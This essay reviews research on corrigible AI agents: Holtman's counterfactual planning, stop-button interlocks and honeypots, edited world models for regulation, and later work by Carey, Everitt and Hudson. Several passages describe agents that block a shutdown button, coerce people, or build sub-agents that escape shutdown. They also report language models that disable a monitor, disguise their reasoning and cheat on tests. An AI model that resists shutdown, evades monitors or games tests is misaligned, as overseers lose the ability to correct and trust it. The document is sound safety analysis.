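To build the safer *counterfactual* agent, Holtman edits the planning world. He redraws the arrows that ran from the later signals I_1, I_2, … to the rewards so that they start at I_0, the current signal, and he removes the arrows from the signals to the actions. The reward at time t becomes I_0(X_t, X_{t+1}). Entering f_huge still changes I_1, but I_1 no longer affects any reward. Both actions now lead to the same reward in the next step, and making paperclips brings 10 more in the current step, so the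 agent makes paperclips.

When the owners enter a new function, the agent receives it as the new I_0, builds a new planning world and pursues the new goal. Before that, it had no direct reason to prevent the change or bring it about. It also had no reason to prepare for it, so it may have to undo some of its own work.

The counterfactual agent behaves exactly like the one in Holtman's 2020 paper, which used a balancing term and needed dense proofs to establish its safety properties. The edited diagram makes the same properties easy to see. The underlying idea, scoring the whole future with the current reward function, is older than either paper. Everitt's group had already drawn it as a diagram in the 2019 survey, and they trace it to 2007 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

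They work through it in a grid world where an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area but starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learner alters the function so that rocks and diamonds both count, and collects both. An agent that scores the future with its current function, but foresees that a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and gathers rocks. A third agent plans as if the current function would govern all its later actions too. It neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds. Holtman's counterfactual agent plans the same way. The diagram that Everitt and colleagues draw for the third agent includes a state they label hypothetical, so it is effectively a planning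 world. Holtman adds the explicit learning system and a general recipe for such edits.

### Indifference and the path to value

The recipe depends on a definition of *indifference*. The agent in a planning world p is indifferent to a node X in p if replacing the function above X with any function F would leave the expected utility of p unchanged.

Nobody can try every F, but the arrows are often enough to show that an agent is indifferent to a node. A node is *downstream* of the policy if a directed path leads to it from a decision node. It is on a *path to value* if a directed path runs from a decision node, through it, to a utility node. Holtman's rule is that an agent is indifferent to every downstream node that is not on a path to value. Since a downstream node can already be reached from a decision node, any directed path from it to a utility node would put it on a path to value. A downstream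 node that is not on a path to value therefore has no directed path to a utility node, so nothing that happens at it can affect utility.

The agent is indifferent to the later signals I_1, I_2, … because they are downstream and off every path to value in the edited planning world. The current signal I_0 is also not on a path to value, because no action can change a signal that has already arrived, but it is not downstream, and the agent's expected utility depends heavily on it.

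The path in this rule is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive. Holtman needs only the easier half of the theorem, that without a path there is no incentive, and this half holds for any number of decisions. To make an agent indifferent to something, a designer finds every path to value that runs through it and deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path remains. Deleting every utility node goes too far, because it makes the agent indifferent to everything and its goal then has no influence on what it does.

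In the terminal example, the agent is indifferent only to the signal. The terminal's metal and electronics belong to X_t, which is still on a path to value because paperclips are made of matter. The agent might therefore dismantle the terminal for spare parts or melt it down to make more paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of parts and scrap metal closer by, so that the agent always has an easier source. The learning system builds the planning world from observation, so the owners have to make this arrangement in the real world and rely on the system to reflect it in the planning world.

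The edit can also affect the people in the planning world. In simulations from Holtman's earlier work on this agent, these people have no working terminal and end up physically attacking the agent. Holtman reports that this has complex and counterintuitive effects on what the agent does in reality.

### Later work on human control and world models

Two years later, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, used influence diagrams to ask what else an agent needs besides indifference. Their diagrams contain an early decision by the agent, a human's request to shut down or continue, a later decision by the agent, the shutdown itself and the human's utility. They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

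- **Obedience:** the agent certainly shuts down when the human asks.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human asks whenever letting it continue would have a lower expected utility than stopping it.
- **Caution:** the expected utility of shutting it down is never below zero, which prevents it from making itself indispensable.

They prove that any such policy has an expected utility of at least zero for the human. Indifference methods guarantee this only under strong assumptions. An indifferent agent plans as if its early decision had no influence on the human's request, which is close to the effect of Holtman's rerouted arrows. It therefore has no reason to keep people informed, to maintain equipment used only during a shutdown, or to avoid building other agents that nobody can shut down. Holtman's counterfactual agent behaves just like one built with an indifference method, so it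 probably has the same problems. A variant called *causal indifference*, in which the agent plans for both possible requests, fixes the last two problems but still does not make the agent keep people informed.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises reward subject to the three conditions. They concede that checking vigilance and caution directly would require knowing the human's true utility function, which would make instructions almost unnecessary. They cite Holtman's earlier paper *Corrigibility with utility preservation* as an example of an indifference method, but do not cite his 2021 paper.

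Everitt has since worked on whether capable agents must have world models at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, which Everitt co-wrote, study an agent that accepts many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that anyone who can query its policy can recover the probability P of any transition between states with an error of at most

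√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and infer from its action which one is more likely to succeed.

The result holds however the agent was built or trained, even without an explicit world model, provided the agent can pursue many goals in a finite, fully observed environment. A second theorem shows that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy contains no useful information about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main claim beyond full observation. The main theorems recover a model from a policy, whereas Holtman starts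 with a model and derives a policy from it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes a newer method that comes closer to Holtman's terminal agent. The method lets the agent refuse changes to its goal without penalty, then rewards it for not refusing. The reward for an action is the predicted total reward under the original goal if the agent took that action and refused updates, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them. (This δ is unrelated to the failure rate above.) The agent maximises only this immediate reward.

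Suppose an agent heading for a target may receive a shutdown request on the way, but can make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. If it refuses updates, the direct route is worth 10 and the detour is worth 8. Under the new reward, taking the direct route and accepting updates is worth 10 + δ, more than any alternative, so the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

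Hudson's agent, like Holtman's, evaluates its options in an imagined future where its goal stays the same. But Hudson builds this into the reward, using learned predictions, so the method also works for agents without an explicit world model. Hudson cites Holtman's 2020 paper but not the 2021 one, and objects that the earlier method has trouble with environments that include the agent itself. Nothing in Hudson's paper suggests that the idea came from Holtman.

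Hudson also tried the method on three language models, using prompts alone. The models got programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating on the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they were told simply to pass the tests, and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1.0 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3 to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated about 90 per cent of the time, as expected, because the method makes an agent accept correction but does not improve its original goal.

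Hudson acknowledges that an agent may still block updates as a side effect of something else it does. In Holtman's scrap-metal problem, for example, the transformed reward still favours dismantling the terminal if doing so yields more paperclips.

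## Deliberately incorrect world models as a safety requirement

Holtman's terminal agent leaves its terminal's signal alone because its designers altered the world in which it plans. In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, Holtman proposes that society could require this technique by law. A regulator could demand that an AI make its decisions with a *specifically incorrect world model*, which its builders have deliberately made wrong in a chosen respect to make those decisions safer or fairer.

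People already do something similar. Children playing pirates can act as if the floor were lava. A shopkeeper may know that customers of one gender are more profitable, but society expects the shopkeeper to treat customers as if this difference did not exist. Civil servants must also disregard certain facts about the citizens they deal with. Holtman writes that many social contracts include such demands and that they are especially severe for powerful players such as governments. He concludes that people may make them of powerful AIs too.

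### How the edited model drives decisions

One diagram in the paper adds an editing step and a second world model to the generic reinforcement learner. An editing program turns the learned world model into a second model that contains the chosen error. The agent then scores its possible actions with the second model, and the rest of its cycle stays the same. The learned model can be as accurate as learning allows, because it influences the agent's actions only through the edited model.

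Other methods have the same effect. Programmers can write the whole world model by hand and put the error in themselves. A company can leave an item out of the reward function, which Holtman interprets as giving the AI an incorrect model of how to make a profit. Without changing the learned predictor itself, designers can also wrap it in a diagram whose arrows make the overall predictions wrong, as in the planning worlds of the January 2021 paper.

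In the post announcing the paper, Holtman applies the idea to fairness in the short term, markets in the medium term and AGI in the long term. He sees these as a continuum, and the breadth of the idea made him more optimistic about the long-term problem. An AI with an edited world model scores lower on its own reward function, so a company that adopted one voluntarily could lose ground to competitors. This is a reason for a regulator to impose the requirement on everyone.

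### Erasing gender

Fairness researchers already build predictive models with deliberate gaps, which they usually describe as improvements. Holtman points to *counterfactual fairness*, a criterion that Matt Kusner and colleagues published in 2017. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair with respect to gender if it would have been the same, or equally probable, had the person's gender been different and all the background variables unchanged.

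Removing gender from the model's inputs is not enough to meet this criterion. Suppose gender affects whether people take career breaks, and a lender's model uses career breaks to predict who will repay a loan. A woman who took a break might not have taken one had she been a man, so the model's prediction about her might have been different even though gender is not an input. A model meets the criterion if it uses only facts that gender does not affect, directly or indirectly.

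Kusner and colleagues showed how a program can edit an unfair model until it is fair by this definition. However, the model has to be a causal graph, and somebody has to decide which arrows belong in it. The criterion also compares the same person in two worlds, only one of which anyone can observe.

Other definitions of fairness exist, and some conflict. Holtman regards the choice between them as a moral one that the people affected should make together. He therefore asks for more work on definitions that programmers can implement and people without technical training can understand.

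### Erasing the regulator

In the market example, a company's AI deals with customers through a website and maximises profit. Customers who feel mistreated may complain to a regulator, which may fine the company. Once the AI's world model represents this accurately, the AI treats expected fines as a cost of doing business and provides expensive services only to customers who are likely to complain if they don't get them.

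Holtman gives no figures, so the ones used here to compare the remedies are invented. Suppose that mistreating a customer gains the company 5, that every complaint leads to a fine of 100, and that three customers, Ann, Ben and Cas, differ only in how likely they are to complain. The table shows the net gain the AI expects from mistreating each customer. The AI mistreats a customer whenever this gain is positive.

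| Customer | Chance of a complaint | Accurate model | Fine erased | Fine multiplied by 100 | Fine plus a direct penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | −15 | +5 | −1,995 | −21 |
| Ben | 1% | +4 | +5 | −95 | −2 |
| Cas | 0.01% | +4.99 | +5 | +4 | −1.01 |

With an accurate model, the AI treats Ann properly and mistreats Ben and Cas. Erasing the fine from either the world model or the reward function ends this discrimination, as Holtman says it will, but it does so by making it profitable to mistreat all three. Erasing a fact from the model removes the AI's motive to respect it as well as its motive to game it. Here, the fine gave the AI a reason to look for customers who would not complain, but it was also the only reason to treat Ann well.

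Holtman also considers counting each fine as 100 times its real size. This protects Ben but not Cas, who would need a factor of more than 500. Holtman notes that multiplying fines arguably works only if all mistreated customers are equally likely to complain, and considers it safer to write a penalty for mistreatment itself into the reward function. Any penalty above 5 protects all three customers, even if nobody complains. However, the company then needs an agreed measure of mistreatment, and the AI may still gain from any kind of mistreatment the measure misses.

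A more careful edit could protect everyone in this example without such a measure. The editing program could give every customer the average chance of complaining, about 7 per cent, instead of erasing the fine. The expected fine would then be about 7 for each customer, more than the gain of 5. Like the shopkeeper's edit, this removes a difference between people but keeps the consequence of treating them badly. It fails if the average chance is below 5 per cent, because the AI would then mistreat everyone. A regulator who demands an incorrect model therefore has to check how the error will affect the AI's behaviour, as well as whether the error is present.

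Holtman does not aim to remove all gaming. Even with fines left out of the reward, the regulator may affect profit in secondary ways that the AI can still learn about. He thinks markets can tolerate some gaming, and that people may even agree to allow certain kinds. He worries about a race to the bottom in which every company and customer has a cheap AI that games everyone else. The social scientist Shoshana Zuboff has argued that computers have already broken the traditional market system in this way. Holtman disagreed in 2021, because he thought this would take at least one more major technical breakthrough. He expected that political agreement on rules could be reached, because most companies would prefer a market that rewards honest dealing.

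### Erasing the stop button

The *safety-interlock agent* in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* plans as if its stop button did nothing. (An interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine under certain conditions.) In the learning world, Holtman adds a node M_t for the agent's operating mode, which is either "go" or "stop". In "go" mode, the agent performs the best action according to its planning world. In "stop" mode, it does nothing, although a more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown routine. The mode changes permanently to "stop" if any of these things happens:

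- Someone presses the stop button.
- The agent has run for more than T_max time steps. This limit helps if its overseers can no longer act.
- The expected utility of the planning world, U_p, exceeds a limit U_max. Holtman treats U_p as a measure of the agent's power, so this interlock should stop an agent whose abilities grow too fast for people to oversee.

The planning world is the same diagram that the factual planning agent uses, without an operating mode. It counts as counterfactual here only because the real machine has interlocks that the diagram lacks. In the planning world, the agent keeps working even if people press the button.

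Suppose the agent makes 10 paperclips per time step, plans ten steps ahead, and expects someone to press the button after the third step. It could prevent this by spending the first step blocking access to the button. With an accurate model, it would expect 30 paperclips if it left the button alone and 90 if it blocked access. In the edited planning world, it expects 100 if it leaves the button alone and 90 if it blocks access, so it doesn't block access. Holtman says such an agent has no *direct incentive* to guard the button.

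Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world from the one in the learning world. Only the planning-world agent has the reward function, and the interlocks do not exist in its world. The real agent, in the learning world, just copies its actions. Some people would object that a sufficiently intelligent agent will see that the interlocks limit its long-term reward and remove them, but Holtman answers that this confuses the two agents. An economist could still describe the real agent as maximising something, such as a point earned each time it follows its policy, but any behaviour is rational by that standard.

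The design also avoids the need to edit a learned model. The learned function L predicts how the environment responds to an action, while the interlocks work inside the compute core and determine which action comes out, so L does not need to represent them. L might still learn their effect from the agent's record if that record includes earlier button presses, because it would contain only inaction after each one. A predictor in which actions have no effect once the button is down would fit this record perfectly, and an agent that planned with it would have a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Such a predictor fails Holtman's definition of reasonable learning, and engineers could expose it by forcing an action while the button is down.

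Interlocks left out of the planning world can also serve as a trap. A clever agent might find a weakness in Holtman's burglar alarms around the compute core. Holtman therefore proposes a *honeypot*, a button in a separate alarmed zone that gives the agent a reward larger than anything it could gain by tampering. The penalty for setting off the honeypot's alarm is larger than this reward but smaller than the penalties in the other zones. An agent with limited resources that finds an easy way past the alarms should then go for the honeypot first. Pressing the button triggers an interlock, which the agent has no motive to disable beforehand because the interlock isn't in its planning world.

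If the planning world contains a readable list of physical objects, designers can edit that too. They could add a barrier around the compute core without paying for a real one, or give the people in the planning world powerful weapons so that the agent expects to lose a fight. They could also delete weapons that people really have, so that the agent does not prepare for them. Holtman warns that strengthening the people in the planning world may make the input-terminal agent more dangerous. Deleting real weapons is easier to combine with that agent's design.

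### Indirect incentives and sub-agents

The safety-interlock agent may still have other reasons to control its button. Holtman imagines it considering a threat to kill everyone unless they help it make paperclips. If its model of human psychology is accurate, it may predict that people will give in more readily once it has blocked access to the button. It then has an *indirect incentive* to block the button, even though pressing it would not stop the agent in its planning world.

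If the agent predicts that its overseers will always reach the button first, it gains nothing by attempting coercion. If it predicts that coercion will probably succeed, U_p may rise above U_max, and the third interlock then stops the agent before it acts. But coercion may also be the agent's best option without raising U_p above that limit, and Holtman concedes that the agent has then become unsafe. He advises overseers to watch for any attempt to block the button.

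The agent may also damage an interlock because its learned model is wrong or because it tries a random action. Holtman accepts that no technique can reduce these risks to zero. He recommends using several independent safety mechanisms, so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail at once. He wants policy debates to settle how much remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits.

Another danger is that the agent builds a *sub-agent*, a second agent to help it. It would build it to increase its reward in the planning world, where interlocks contribute nothing, so it would probably leave them out. U_p measures the combined power of both agents, so the third interlock may stop the main agent before the sub-agent is finished. If U_p passes the limit after that, the interlock stops the main agent while the sub-agent keeps running. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping sub-agents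 unsolved.

Leaving the stop button out of the agent's world model has the same double effect as leaving out the fine. An agent that expected to be stopped might build a sub-agent to carry on its work. The safety-interlock agent has no such motive, but it also has no reason to make sure that people can stop the sub-agents it builds for other purposes.

### Would learning undo the edit?

When Holtman announced *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* online, a commenter objected that the learned model would compensate for the distortions. Holtman replied that this would require an unusual coincidence, because the learned model would have to contain errors that exactly cancelled the later edit and made the second model correct.

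If the editing program subtracts 100 from every predicted fine, a learned model that predicted fines of 200 would defeat it, because the edited model would then predict the true fine of 100. But a learning program that is rewarded only for accurate predictions is not rewarded for predicting 200 when real fines are 100. The editing program can also set every predicted fine to 0 instead of subtracting a fixed amount, which works whatever the learned model predicted. Another option Holtman mentions is for the program to keep adjusting the model until it passes a test.

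Compensation can happen only if a feedback loop rewards the learning program for how well the agent's decisions turn out. Holtman prefers to prevent this by using a design that learns an explicit world model from observations. He admits that such a loop can be harder to rule out in model-free designs, and that "all bets are off" if an attacker manipulates what the agent observes.

The commenter partly withdrew the objection, agreeing that there is no incentive to compensate as long as the editing step is sensibly erased from the learning step. If engineers could find the part of a model that detects a customer's gender, they could legitimately hold it at a middle value to make the system less sensitive to gender.

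### Can anyone find the fact to erase?

A harder problem, according to the same commenter, is that learned models sometimes store knowledge in a distributed way that makes it difficult to remove, so an edit can only be shown to work by testing the system. Many regulators and business people are wary of that kind of evidence.

Holtman had already acknowledged the technical half of this problem in 2021. A deep neural network may spread even a simple fact, such as the floor being wooden, over a huge number of values that nobody can interpret. He said that writing a program to reliably change these values so that the model represents the floor as lava was an open research problem.

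Later work on toy networks helps explain the difficulty. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share neurons, but some of its connections then link unrelated concepts. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections *interference weights*. They consider them a central issue in moving from explaining what a model does in one example to reasoning about the model more broadly. A regulator needs this broader understanding because an edit has to work for every customer. Olah, Turner and Conerly did not test any edits, so their work gives a reason to expect difficulty but does not show that editing fails.

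Testing is more practical for some uses than for others. In the market case, an auditor could give the AI pairs of invented customers who differ only in how likely they are to complain, and compare how it treats them. The auditor would not need to understand the network, and an occasional failure would be tolerable. A failure involving the stop button of a very capable agent could be irreversible, which is a good reason to prefer Holtman's wrapping method there. Holtman once remarked online that it would be easy to make an AGI believe that 222 + 222 = 555, if anyone had the technology to build one. This confidence is more justified when the designers can put the error in a diagram outside the network than when they have to find every trace of a fact inside it.

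### Recognising that someone has pressed the button

In an online discussion of Holtman's 2019 paper *Corrigibility with utility preservation*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner questioned whether designers can identify the event that matters, writing that nobody knows how to robustly pick out things in an agent's world model. Holtman called this misleading because today's AI systems routinely recognise simple signals, such as the signal from a stop button.

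Turner accepted this for existing systems, but asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from the button could tell whether people were pressing it or a rock had fallen on it. Holtman replied that his agent does not try to tell the difference and stops at any press, whatever the cause. He accepted that a stray rock might occasionally cause inconvenience, because he did not trust a learned system to distinguish people from rocks in every possible emergency.

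This is a good answer for the interlock, which only has to read a signal. Turner's doubt is more serious for edits that depend on a concept. To erase a customer's gender or the existence of a regulator, the editing program has to find everything in the model that represents it, and no single signal carries that information.

The two also disagreed about testing. Holtman argued that designers can make even an opaque model highly reliable by testing it in the conditions where it will work and then keeping those conditions stable. Turner objected that people might not survive such tests of an AGI, and asked whether keeping conditions stable would mean pausing the world. Holtman gave the example of a paperclip factory whose owners use physical barriers and human overseers with a kill switch to keep the agent in and to keep intruders and radically new technologies out. He conceded that none of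 this would work with complete certainty. He also advised that, without massive breakthroughs, no one should build an AGI that rebuilds its entire reasoning system. The factory example offers little help with the market-facing AI, because its customers and competitors keep changing, so a regulator would have to repeat the tests for as long as the system is in use.
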